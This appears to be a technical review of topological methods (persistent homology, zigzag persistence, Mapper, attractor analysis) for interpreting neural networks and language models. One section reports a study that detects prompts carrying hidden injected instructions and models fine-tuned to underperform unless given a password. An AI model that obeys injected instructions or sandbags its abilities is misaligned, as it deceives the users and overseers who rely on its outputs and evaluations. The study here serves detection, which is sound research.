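Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, looked for holes in the sequence of tokens. After each epoch (a full pass through the training data), they fed 2,000 sentences to a model and computed a separate barcode for each sentence, with one point per token. They condensed each barcode into a score called *perforation*:

φ = β₁ log 2 + β₂ log 3 + β₃ log 5 + ...

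Each dimension has its own prime number, and e^φ equals 2^β₁ × 3^β₂ × 5^β₃ and so on. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so φ determines every Betti number from β₁ upwards. Fitz and colleagues conclude that perforation, like the Betti numbers, doesn't change when a shape bends or stretches.

Fitz and colleagues trained LSTM language models on English, German and Japanese. In all three languages, the perforation of the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens, mostly within the first 20 epochs. The perforation of the input embeddings, which represent tokens without context, fell from the mid-teens to near zero. When they trained the same design on random sequences of words, the perforation of the hidden states stayed near zero.

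The developers of the Pythia transformers published checkpoints from throughout training. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, perforation dropped sharply at the start of training and stayed below about 2 in every layer, whereas it settled between 3 and 6 in the middle layers of a convolutional language model. Fitz and colleagues suggest that the full connectivity of transformer blocks keeps their representations free of holes.

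### What perforation measures

The invariance argument holds for the Betti numbers of a true shape, but the computed perforation is a count of bars from a sample. For example, a circle has one loop and a perforation of 0.69, but the twelve evenly spaced points on it produce one H1 bar and three H2 bars, so their perforation, counting both loops and cavities, is 0.69 + 3 × 1.10 = 3.99. Averaging over 2,000 sentences also loses the encoding, because an average of 15 doesn't correspond to any particular set of Betti numbers.

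A sentence gives only a few dozen points at most, in a space with several hundred dimensions, and such a cloud has many accidental loops. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens whose vectors have equal length and random directions. In so many dimensions, the 190 distances between them come in nearly random order. A new edge opens a loop if its endpoints are already connected but have no neighbour in common, since a common neighbour would complete a triangle. When a fraction p of the edges is present, the chance that none of the other 18 points is a common neighbour is

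(1 − p²)¹⁸

which averages 0.205 as p goes from 0 to 1. About 39 of the 190 edges therefore arrive without completing a triangle. Nineteen of these only connect separate pieces, so about 20 open a loop. The perforation from loops alone is then about 20 × 0.69 = 14.

Values in the mid-teens therefore don't require any structure beyond a spread over many dimensions. Similarly, Fitz and colleagues found that an untrained Pythia model scored high on words drawn with equal probability, and they attribute this to random connections that form many loops.

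The LSTM result may still reflect a real effect. A network that learns from natural text has to store different information after each word, so its states may spread in more directions as it improves, while a network trained on random words has nothing useful to remember. Principal component analysis would measure this spread directly, but Fitz and colleagues report no comparison between that measure and perforation.

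The contrast with transformers is also hard to interpret because the LSTM and Pythia models differed in training data, tokens and size as well as architecture. If a few units dominate the distances in one model, its points lie close to a low-dimensional set and have fewer accidental loops. A better test would pool states from many sentences and compare each model's barcode with one from a Gaussian cloud with the same covariances.

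### Following holes from layer to layer

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, treat a model's layers as time steps. Each point is the last token's vector for one prompt, and the cloud of points moves from layer to layer. They describe this as a discrete dynamical system, although the update rule changes at every layer and each prompt's point moves independently of the others.

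Ordinary persistent homology can't follow a hole through layers because it needs each complex to contain the one before. Between layers, some links between prompts appear and others disappear. *Zigzag persistence* gets round this by inserting the overlap of each pair of neighbouring complexes:

K₁ ⊇ (K₁ ∩ K₂) ⊆ K₂ ⊇ (K₂ ∩ K₃) ⊆ K₃ ...

Each overlap is contained in both neighbouring complexes, so the algorithm can use the shared simplices to match a hole in one layer with a hole in the next. The output is still a barcode, but its bars start and end at layers instead of distances.

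Gardinazzi and colleagues built each complex by linking every prompt to its four nearest neighbours and filling in groups whose members were all linked. They studied four 32-layer models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia), using 16 sets of 500 prompts. Their main measure is the fraction of loops in one layer that persist without interruption to another.

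The analysis identified four phases across the layers. Early layers produce many short-lived loops, which indicates that prompts change neighbours quickly. Loops born in the middle layers tend to last longest. The prompts then make only small adjustments until the last two or three layers, where they rearrange again, probably as the model prepares its output. The pattern was similar across models and across datasets of film reviews, general text, mathematics and code.

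These loops are poor evidence of holes in a behavioural manifold. With 500 prompts and four neighbours each, a graph has up to 2,000 links, which could form about 1,500 independent cycles before any triangles fill them. A neighbour graph on a filled disc also has such cycles, although the disc has no hole. Gardinazzi and colleagues also chose the number of neighbours that gave the most holes. The bars are better evidence of how long neighbourhoods last across layers. A simpler measure to compare them with is the share of nearest neighbours that two layers have in common. Zigzag persistence may have one advantage over that measure, because a loop can survive even when some of its links change.

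*Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) presents a method that connects layers by grouping the points of each layer into overlapping sets and using the network's own mapping to relate the sets in successive layers. It gives one barcode across scales within a layer and another across layers at a fixed scale. The method applies to simple feedforward networks, and the experiments use synthetic and medical data.

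### Choosing layers to remove

Gardinazzi and colleagues also tested whether zigzag persistence is useful for pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing layers. They first removed blocks of five neighbouring layers at different depths. Removing early blocks reduced accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-choice language test, to close to chance. Removing later blocks reduced it much less, except near the end of the model.

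They then removed the layers in which the likelihood of short-lived loops surviving was within 10% of its peak. For comparison, they removed the same number of layers using two existing rules that measure how similar a layer's output is to its input. Both of these rules selected the same layers. The table gives accuracy in percent after pruning, with the zigzag rule first.

| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag (text completion) | WinoGrande |
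|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.4 vs 44.0 | 44.7 vs 42.8 | 68.7 vs 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4 vs 53.4 | 41.6 vs 41.6 | 70.0 vs 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 vs 38.2 | 36.7 vs 34.5 | 66.5 vs 63.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | not reported | 31.4 vs 35.0 | 55.7 vs 58.1 |

The zigzag rule did better in five comparisons, worse in three and equally well in three. Its only large advantage, for Mistral on MMLU, could be specific to that model. The zigzag rule also set the number of layers to remove, which may have favoured it. Both approaches substantially reduced accuracy from the unpruned Llama 3's 65.1% on MMLU and 61.4% on HellaSwag.

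The later paper *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) is theoretical and uses no external data or code, so it doesn't add evidence on this question.

### Normal and adversarial prompts

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) compared barcodes from normal prompts with barcodes from prompts whose retrieved text contained a hidden instruction. They studied six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer and condition, they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 last-token vectors and reduced each barcode to 41 summary numbers, such as the average death of H0 bars and the number of H1 bars.

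A logistic regression on these summaries classified every held-out subsample correctly in all six models. Adversarial prompts generally gave fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", although the points are farther apart. However, the difference in loop count reversed in the last layer of the smallest model and had no consistent direction in the largest.

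Simpler methods did almost as well on a harder task. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, separated *individual* vectors from one of the models with at least 99.5% accuracy in each of the five layers tested. The topological classifier received 4,096 vectors at a time. Averaging that many vectors reduces random variation by a factor of 64, so even a small difference between the two conditions would become obvious. The training and test subsamples also shared many vectors, because 64 separate subsamples of 4,096 would need 262,144 examples and the test set had a little over 62,000.

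The most informative summary was the average death of the H0 bars. This is the average link length in the shortest network connecting the points, so it mainly measures how far apart they are. In the last layer of Mistral 7B, loops from adversarial prompts formed 14.7 units later on average than loops from non-adversarial prompts and filled 15.1 units later, but lasted only 0.3 units longer. A larger cloud would produce most of that difference. But size alone can't explain why there were roughly 166 fewer loops, because enlarging a cloud doesn't change the number of bars. A difference in density or in the number of directions the points spread in could explain it, as with perforation.

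Fay and colleagues also computed a ratio that doesn't involve topology. For a group of neighbouring points, it divides the variance in all the secondary directions by the variance in the main one. In the middle layers, the ratio was higher than normal for hidden instructions that the model followed or ignored, and lower than normal for those it refused. The ratio relates the geometry to the model's behaviour more directly than the loop count does.

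A second experiment used two models fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. In Llama 3 8B, the underperforming state mostly showed the expected pattern, with later and fewer loops. In Mistral 7B, the difference in birth and death times reversed in the deeper layers. The evidence for a consistent signature across different kinds of manipulation is therefore weaker than the perfect classification suggests.

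In a third analysis, each point was a neuron, and its two coordinates were its activations in successive layers. The total length of H1 bars differed between normal and adversarial prompts, and the difference disappeared when Fay and colleagues shuffled the neurons. This is good evidence that the effect depends on how activations are paired across the two layers. The correlation between the layers would be a useful baseline, since it also depends on that pairing.

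Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods can separate the two conditions and present topology as a way to describe the difference. For that purpose, topology's lack of an advantage in accuracy matters less, but the description still needs to be compared with measures of spread and dimension.

### The shape of written reasoning

In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning steps that eight models generated when solving problems from a US mathematics competition. They collected 180 solutions from each model, split each solution into steps, and converted every step into a vector with a separate sentence encoder. The vectors therefore represent the text, not the internal states of the model that wrote it.

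The researchers scored the quality of each solution by aligning its steps with an expert's, using an algorithm from DNA and protein analysis, and averaging the similarity of the matched steps. They then tried to predict this score from either 28 topological features or six features of a graph that links successive steps.

Averaged over the eight models, the topological features explained 23.6% of the variation in the score, compared with 6.4% for the graph features. Much of this gap comes from the larger number of topological features. About 25 of the 28 are independent, and with 180 solutions per model, 25 features of pure noise would explain about 14% of the variation on average, compared with about 3% for six, the number of graph features. After the standard correction for the number of features, the topological features still explained more, at 11.2% compared with 3.2%, and they did better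 in seven of the eight models. When Tan and colleagues fitted all 1,440 solutions together, the corrected figure for the topological features was only 6.9%.

A simple statistic, the length of the solution, might explain this result. Every step creates one H0 bar, so the number of H0 bars gives the length of the solution as an input to the regression. Tan and colleagues compared topological features, graph features and both together, but did not test length alone. The quality score may also depend on length, because a longer solution has more steps that could match the expert's.

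They advise against reading a loop as a detour in the reasoning, because a different encoder, distance or way of splitting the text can create or remove loops without changing the argument.

### The circles of days and months

Joshua Engels and co-authors found the clearest loops in language models using *sparse autoencoders* rather than persistent homology. These networks rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online article, recounts that some of these features form circles that correspond to the days of the week or the months of the year. Wurgaft and colleagues found a related loop of days in Llama 3.1 8B.

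Persistent homology could have detected such a circle, but the barcode alone would have been weak evidence. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 give a single H1 bar, from 0.87 to 1.95. But the same calculation as for the 20 tokens gives an average of 1.8 loops for seven points with distances in random order.

The order of the labels is much stronger evidence. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring starting point and direction, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar order. For twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. An analyst who finds a loop by homology can run the same check by assigning circular coordinates and reading off the order.

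Engels and co-authors also tested the circles by changing the activations inside a model and observing its answers. The studies of sentences, layers, adversarial prompts and reasoning traces described above don't report altering a hole in this way. Gardinazzi and colleagues intervened by pruning whole layers, which removes everything those layers compute, so their pruning can't show that the model uses a particular loop.

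### The case for using topology

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal components and the computations they perform. Advocates of topology argue that the field's usual tools don't show how those components are arranged. A sparse autoencoder, for example, produces a long list of features without showing which ones belong together. Mapping those relationships could reveal a circle, a branching family or a gradual progression that nobody thought to look for.

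The article on topological data analysis recommends *Mapper*, a different method from persistent homology. Mapper divides the data into overlapping groups, draws a node for each group, and joins two nodes when their groups share points. In the image classifier VGG16, Mapper produced a ring of weight vectors in the first two layers, corresponding to light–dark gradients at different angles.

The article also concedes that applying topology directly to a language model's weights or activations gives "limited insights", and instead applies Mapper to sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-2 small. One branch of the resulting graph runs from phrases such as "associated with" through words such as "connect" and "belong" to phrases such as "in conjunction with". A follow-up comment reports a large group of features that respond to the previous token, most of which had misleading automatic descriptions.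 Exposing these labelling errors is a practical benefit of the map. The article doesn't compare Mapper with ordinary clustering, which might have found the same group.

Fay and colleagues also argue that barcodes are easier to compare across models than autoencoder dictionaries, provided that the analyst controls for scale, dimension and sampling density. Two models' dictionaries are hard to compare because each is specific to one set of weights, but barcodes need no shared axes.

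### Connected components only

*HOLE* (Homological Observation of Latent Embeddings; Athreya and Rosen, 2025) avoids the problem of accidental loops by using only H0, which tracks clusters rather than holes. The method applies to classifiers, including image models and transformers that label text, rather than to models that generate text.

Athreya and Rosen record activations in selected layers as points and track which points join as the distance threshold grows. They show the result in three linked displays: a flow diagram of how clusters merge, a plot of where the clusters lie in space, and a heatmap of the distances between them. Each point keeps its class label, so a user can see which classes a layer separates and at what distance they begin to mix.

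HOLE leaves out loops because it is meant to show whether a network keeps its classes apart. A ring-shaped class can be well or badly separated from the others, and its H1 bar doesn't measure that separation. The paper uses HOLE to compare layers and study the effects of noisy inputs and model compression, and reports patterns associated with class separation and robustness.

With H0 alone, the topological statistic is nearly the same as a simpler one. *Single-linkage clustering*, a standard method that joins points in order of distance, gives the same merging distances as the H0 barcode. HOLE therefore mainly contributes a way to display the clusters across distances and layers with their labels attached. Single linkage is also known to have a weakness: a thin chain of intermediate points can join two otherwise distinct classes at a small distance. A user should check whether an early merger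 involves most of both classes or only a few points between them.

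## What a barcode cannot show, and which other methods can

A barcode depends only on the distances between recorded states, so shuffling the rows of the recording, reversing it or playing it ten times faster leaves every bar unchanged. But a network's computation consists largely of the order in which it visits states and how fast it moves between them, so very different computations can have the same barcode.

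### Three rings with one barcode

This example uses three systems with two variables each. The first two are easiest to write with a radius r and an angle θ, where a prime marks the rate of change.

The *clock* follows r' = r(1 − r²) and θ' = 1. Its radius approaches 1 from any start except the centre, so the state settles into a limit cycle with a period of 2π ≈ 6.28 time units.

The *memory* has the same equation for r, but θ' = 0. The radius still settles at 1 and the angle stays at its starting value, so every point on the circle is a fixed point. Runs from many starting angles together cover the circle.

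The *follower* is a linear filter with a circular input, x' = −x + √2 cos t and y' = −y + √2 sin t. After a transient, its state also moves round a circle of radius 1, an eighth of a lap behind the input. This is a very simple case of generalised synchronisation.

Twelve evenly spaced states from the clock, the memory or the follower give the same single H1 bar, from 0.518 to 1.732, but the three are very different explanations of a network. The clock measures elapsed time, apart from the number of whole laps completed. Only the memory can hold an angle still, and it doesn't measure time. The follower does neither without its input. Three tests distinguish them.

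| Test | Clock | Memory | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off any input | Keeps circulating | Stays where it is | Shrinks towards zero, with 5% of the radius left after 3 time units |
| Push the state 30° along the ring | Keeps circulating, 30° ahead for good | Stays at the new angle | Returns to within 1.5° of its old course after 3 time units |
| Push the radius out to 1.2 | Back to 1.02 after 1 time unit | Back to 1.02 after 1 time unit | Back to 1.07 after 1 time unit |

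Switching off the input distinguishes all three. Pushing the radius doesn't distinguish any of them, but it shows that the ring attracts nearby states. A network that added up its inputs without correcting errors would stay at a radius of 1.2. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) describes the same contrast for continuous attractors, where a small push away from the manifold dies out and a push along it persists.

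In a large network, a random push is a poor test of movement along the ring. With 100 units, only about a tenth of the push's length typically lies along any one direction, so nearly all of it goes off the ring. Overwriting the state with one recorded at a different angle is a better test.

### A ring that needs noise

Trained networks can also fall between these three cases. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to imitate a *hidden Markov model*, a process that jumps at random between a few hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The networks received only random noise as input. One might expect a stable fixed point for each hidden state, with the noise moving the network from one to another.

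Without input, every run ended at the same fixed point. With noise, the state moved in one direction round a closed orbit, slowly through regions that corresponded to different outputs and quickly between them. When the researchers restarted a network from the same state with different noise, runs from a slow region spread apart, while runs that had begun to cross between regions followed nearly the same path.

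Like the follower, this network collapses without input, so an analyst who recorded only autonomous runs would find a point. Its input, however, is noise that contains no ring. If the analyst recorded only driven runs, they would probably find a ring in the network's activity, and delay vectors of the noise would have no matching loop. They would then be right to attribute the ring to the recurrent weights, but could easily miss that it needs noise to exist.

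Torre and colleagues report that the ring's radius also grows in proportion to the variance of the input noise. Their published update rule has no offset, so multiplying all inputs by a positive number c multiplies all long-run states by c. The radius should therefore be proportional to the standard deviation instead, unless the trained networks contain offsets that the formula omits. In both cases, more noise moves both ends of the H1 bar without changing the number of loops.

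The researchers then looked for the cause of the crossings in a network trained on a two-state model. They found two groups of three "kick neurons" that were silent in the slow regions and active during crossings. Larger populations of neurons accumulated noise and pushed the kick neurons towards their threshold. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise that reached them through these populations, kept the state in its current slow region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot. Comparable changes to other neurons left the crossings intact. Because each comparison used the same starting state and the same noise, the results are good evidence of causation, which a barcode cannot provide.

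### Searching for fixed points and slow points

The most common way to study the motion itself is to look for states where it stops. David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out a standard procedure in 2013. The analyst holds the input u constant and defines

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, u) − h‖²

where F is the network's update rule, so q grows with the distance the state moves in one step. Starting from many recorded states, an optimiser adjusts h to make q as small as possible. If q reaches zero, h is a fixed point. If q stops at a small positive value, h is a *slow point*, which can matter just as much in a task that ends before the state has drifted far.

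The analyst then computes the Jacobian at each point. If an eigenvalue has magnitude greater than 1, some small displacements grow, and if it is complex, they also rotate.

With the input off, this search distinguishes the three rings. For the clock, it finds only an unstable fixed point at the centre, where displacements grow and rotate. For the memory, it finds a full circle of fixed points and an unstable one at the centre, where displacements grow without rotating. For the follower, it finds one stable fixed point at the centre.

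The search can also show how a ring arises. DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, trained 32-unit networks on a task with two input symbols. The correct response to one symbol depended on the time of day. A day lasted ten steps, and the inputs did not include a clock. The trained networks' states formed two rings, one for each possible most recent symbol, and the position along a ring corresponded to the time of day.

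For each symbol, the search found a single unstable fixed point. Early in training, these points were stable and states spiralled into them. The spirals decayed more slowly as training continued, until the largest eigenvalue exceeded 1 in magnitude and a lasting oscillation appeared. Averaged over 15 training runs, accuracy on the time-dependent symbol passed 75% at about this stage. A series of barcodes might show when the rings appeared, but it couldn't show that a loss of stability caused them.

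However, fixed-point search doesn't find orbits. An unstable fixed point doesn't guarantee an orbit around it, so DelMastro and colleagues confirmed the orbits by running the networks. Torre and colleagues found that linearising around fixed points gave limited insight into the noise-driven networks, because the only fixed point didn't explain the motion. The search can also miss a fixed point if no starting state leads to it, and it needs the update rule, which a brain recording doesn't provide.

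### Tracing the boundaries between basins

Fixed points alone don't show each attractor's *basin*, the set of starting states that lead to it. The boundary between two basins is often the *stable manifold* of a saddle, meaning the set of states that flow into an unstable fixed point or cycle.

Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, compute these boundaries for networks whose units replace negative values with zero. Each unit is either on or off, and the update rule is linear wherever the same units are on. The algorithm uses this in four steps:

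1. Find the saddles with an existing search method for such networks.
2. In the saddle's own region, take the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. They span the first piece of the stable manifold, which is flat.
3. Sample points on this piece and run the network backwards until they enter neighbouring regions.
4. Fit a flat or curved piece to the points in each new region, and repeat from step 3.

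Running the network backwards requires each state to have only one predecessor. The researchers encourage this with a penalty during training, and applying it to about 1% of the regions was nearly always enough.

In one example, a 25-unit network trained on voltage recordings from a neuron had a 38-step cycle, corresponding to regular spiking, and a stable fixed point, corresponding to rest. States recorded only during spiking would not reveal the fixed point. The basin boundary lay about 1.2 from the fixed point and 2.3 from the lowest point of the cycle, so a smaller push can take the network out of rest than out of spiking when it is at that lowest point.

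The method can also test a network on states outside its training data. A network trained only on states from the Lorenz attractor had a saddle away from the attractor, and the saddle's stable and unstable manifolds agreed well with those of the original equations. The barcode of a closed-loop run on the attractor can't show this agreement.

Eisenmann and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their algorithm. In chaotic systems the manifolds can fold into fractals, which flat and curved pieces can't describe. In the worst case, the number of regions doubles with every additional on–off unit, although trained networks seem to use relatively few of these regions. The algorithm also misses the boundary belonging to any saddle its first step fails to find.

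### Comparing rules of motion

To compare two networks, an analyst can fit a rule of motion to each and measure how far apart the rules are. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced a method of this kind called *Dynamical Similarity Analysis* (DSA). It forms delay vectors from the states of each network and fits a matrix A that predicts the next delay vector from the present one. A non-linear rule can become nearly linear in enough dimensions, so a single matrix may describe the whole motion. The distance between the two networks is

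min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where C is any rotation or reflection.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks trained to hold three bits. A direct comparison of shapes grouped the networks by architecture, whereas DSA gave distances near zero between them, as expected for networks with equivalent dynamics. The researchers also ran the opposite test on three noisy systems with different dynamics: one with two stable states, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable point. They tuned the inputs to make the average trajectories indistinguishable, but DSA still separated the systems almost perfectly because it used the variation between individual runs.

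In another test, they removed neurons from a ring attractor to cut it open into a curved line, then gradually closed the cut. The longest H1 bars indicated that the data became more ring-like. The DSA distance from the fully cut network, an angle between 0 and π, stayed near zero until the ring was almost closed, then jumped to nearly π/2.

DSA separates the memory ring from the other two, but not the clock from the follower. With twelve noiseless states per lap, the best matrix is a rotation by 30° for both the clock and the follower, and the identity for the memory. The distance from the clock is therefore 0.73 for the memory and zero for the follower.

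*InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fitting one matrix to the effect of the current state and another to the effect of the input. The paper tests the method on four simulated systems, made by pairing each of two recurrent matrices with each of two input matrices. In a sample run, InputDSA scored 0.94 for grouping the systems by recurrent matrix, where 1 means perfect separation, and DSA scored 0.60. InputDSA would still fail on the follower if the input only rotated steadily, because the state would then always be a fixed rotation of the input and many pairs of matrices would fit equally well. The fit can separate the two effects only if the input also varies in some other way.

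Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, raise a more basic objection to DSA. Two systems are *conjugate* if relabelling the states of one turns its rule into the other's, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), where f and g are the rules and h is the relabelling. This is a natural definition of "the same dynamics", but the relabelling usually changes the fitted matrix in a way that isn't a rotation. When they applied smooth relabellings to a simple contracting system, its normalised DSA distance from the original rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. DSA can also miss a real difference. They describe two systems whose exact operators match under a generalised rotation, although one has four fixed points and the other six.

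Ostrow and colleagues mention that C could be any invertible matrix if the analyst cares only about conjugacy. This would remove some false differences but could add false matches. Godara and colleagues instead allow only matrices that come from an actual relabelling. The analyst then has to supply a family of candidate relabellings, which always contained the right one in the paper's tests. When the relationship between two trained networks is unknown, a DSA distance is therefore only suggestive evidence about whether their dynamics match. Ostrow and colleagues recommend using DSA with shape analysis when comparing models with data.

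### Topology that keeps the direction of motion

Several topological methods use the flow as well as the points. The oldest uses *linking numbers*, the winding counts that Uribarri and Mindlin used on their autoencoders. Linking numbers can detect twists that homology misses. For example, a flat ring-shaped band and a Möbius band both have Betti numbers 1, 1, 0, but a loop along the middle and a loop along the edge are unlinked in the flat band and linked once in the Möbius band.

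A *template* summarises this information for a chaotic attractor. It is a branched surface that merges trajectories with the same future and shows how strips of them split, twist and rejoin. To build one, the analyst finds nearly closed stretches of the trajectory, computes their linking numbers and looks for a surface that would produce the same numbers. Templates, like linking numbers, work only in three dimensions.

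A *templex* extends the idea to more dimensions. The analyst covers the point cloud with cells and draws an arrow from each cell to the cells that the flow enters next. The analyst can then find the holes from the cells and use the arrows to trace the flow's routes around them. The result depends on how the analyst builds the cells, and covering a high-dimensional cloud well takes a lot of data.

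*Cycling signatures* describe short stretches of a trajectory by the holes they go round. In the clock, every stretch longer than a lap goes round the ring, while in the memory no stretch does. The follower has the same signature as the clock because the method records where the state went, not what drove it there.

The *Conley index* describes a region of state space together with the part of its edge where the flow leaves. To compute it, the analyst shrinks the exit to a single point and takes the homology of the result, ignoring the component that contains that point. In the clock, the flow enters the region between r = 0.5 and r = 1.5 through both edges and never leaves, so the index is the homology of the region, 1, 1, 0. If we reverse the sign of r', the circle repels nearby states, the flow leaves through both edges and the index becomes 0, 1, 1. A barcode of states on the circle would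 be the same in both cases.

The index is useful because it stays the same under any change in the weights that leaves the flow across the edges pointing the same way. For the same reason, it can't distinguish the clock from the memory, since changing θ' from 1 to 0 doesn't affect that flow. In a network with many units, it is also hard to verify the direction of flow over the whole edge of a region.

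### When a ring of fixed points breaks

The memory requires θ' to be exactly zero, and almost any change to the weights spoils this. Ságodi and co-authors, in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two units that inhibit each other. A version with adjustable inhibition w is

x₁' = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)

x₂' = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁)

With w = 1, every state on the segment x₁ + x₂ = 1 between the axes is a fixed point, so the difference d = x₁ − x₂ can store a continuous value. While both units are active, d' = (w − 1)d. At w = 0.99, the stored value halves about every 69 time units and is eventually lost. At w = 1.01, it grows until one unit switches off, leaving two stable states, which can store one bit.

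Over 10 time units, however, the stored value changes by only about 10% in either case. States off the line still return to it about 200 times faster than they move along it. A theorem by Neil Fenichel explains why the line persists. If a smooth system has a closed and bounded manifold of fixed points that attracts nearby states strongly enough, then after a small change the system still has an attracting slow manifold of the same shape close to the original.

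In the long run, either stable points and saddles alternate round a broken ring, or the state circulates slowly in a limit cycle. The memory and the clock are therefore two ends of a continuous range, and θ' = 0.001 is much closer to the memory.

Ságodi and colleagues also prove that the average error after time t is at most t times the highest speed on the manifold. At a top speed of 0.001, a state on a ring of radius 1 moves at most 0.1 in 100 time units, or about 6°. Divisive normalisation, which scales each unit's activity by the activity of the population, may help keep this speed low. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports top speeds of roughly 0.0001 to 0.001 in networks that use it.

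Ságodi and colleagues trained networks of five designs, with 64 to 256 units, either to remember a target on a circle or to add up a turning speed. Most learned solutions were rings with alternating stable points and saddles, but the number of stable points varied widely. Networks with similar errors over the 256 steps used in training could have very different errors later. If k stable points are evenly spaced, the largest eventual error is 180°/k, or 45° for four points and 15° for twelve.

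A less common solution was a slow torus around a repelling ring, with limit cycles on its surface. A good sample of that torus would have Betti numbers 1, 2, 1, which could suggest two stored angles when the task has only one. The second angle would just be the phase of an oscillation.

These results support the use of topology in one respect, because most of the networks that solved the task in much the same way shared the slow ring, even though their number of fixed points differed. Ságodi and colleagues conclude that the continuous attractor remains a good model of this kind of memory, even if no real network contains an exact one. That seems right over the delays the network was trained on. A ring in a barcode doesn't justify the same claim over longer delays, since it could equally come from a memory with four stable states or from a slow clock. An analyst who calls a ring a memory should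 therefore report the speed along it and the length of the task.

### Weights, causes and states outside the recording

Even with the motion added, four limits remain for anyone who wants to explain a network through its barcode.

**A barcode can't identify the weights responsible for a shape**, because many weight matrices produce states with the same shape. This is arguably the purpose of the method. Huang and colleagues call the topology of activity a more invariant measure than its geometry, which depends on the neurons sampled. With circular coordinates, an analyst can also plot each unit's activity against the angle and then inspect the weights between the units that respond to it. This narrows the search, but a unit that only reads the angle can respond as clearly as one that helps to maintain it. Torre and colleagues needed both the weight matrix and the silencing experiments to identify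 their kick neurons.

**A hole may play no part in the behaviour.** The states could contain a perfect ring in a plane that the output layer does not use, and the barcode would be the same as if it did. Any purely descriptive method has this problem, but a ring suggests a precise experiment that can provide causal evidence. The analyst moves the state from one angle on the ring to another, leaves its other components alone and checks whether the output changes by the matching amount. As a control, the analyst also pushes the state equally far in an unrelated direction. If the output follows the angle all the way round, this is better evidence that the ring affects behaviour than a change in output after silencing the ring, because damage alone can disrupt an output for many reasons.

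**A barcode describes only the states in the recording.** The network may have a second attractor that no run reached. The behavioural manifold was never meant to include such states, but an analyst can look for them by widening the inputs and starting states. This helps, but it can still miss an attractor. If 1% of starting states lead to a second attractor, 100 random starts miss it about 37% of the time. Methods that use the network's equations, such as boundary tracing, are better suited to checking for one.

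**Many computations use manifolds without holes.** Torre and colleagues cite networks that classify the direction of motion or the sentiment of a text by adding up evidence along a line attractor. A barcode can't distinguish such a line from a single fixed point. One reply is that a reliable absence of holes still rules out a ring or a torus, and that a separate estimate of dimension can distinguish a line from a point.

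Another option is to change the filtration. Instead of increasing the distance at which states count as neighbours, the analyst can fix the neighbours and add states in order of speed, slowest first. On a decision curve with two stable ends and an unstable middle, three pieces appear near zero speed. Adjacent pieces merge when the threshold reaches the highest speed on the stretch between them, so H0 shows the number of fixed points and the peak speeds between them. This method requires the speed at every state, which the point cloud alone doesn't contain.
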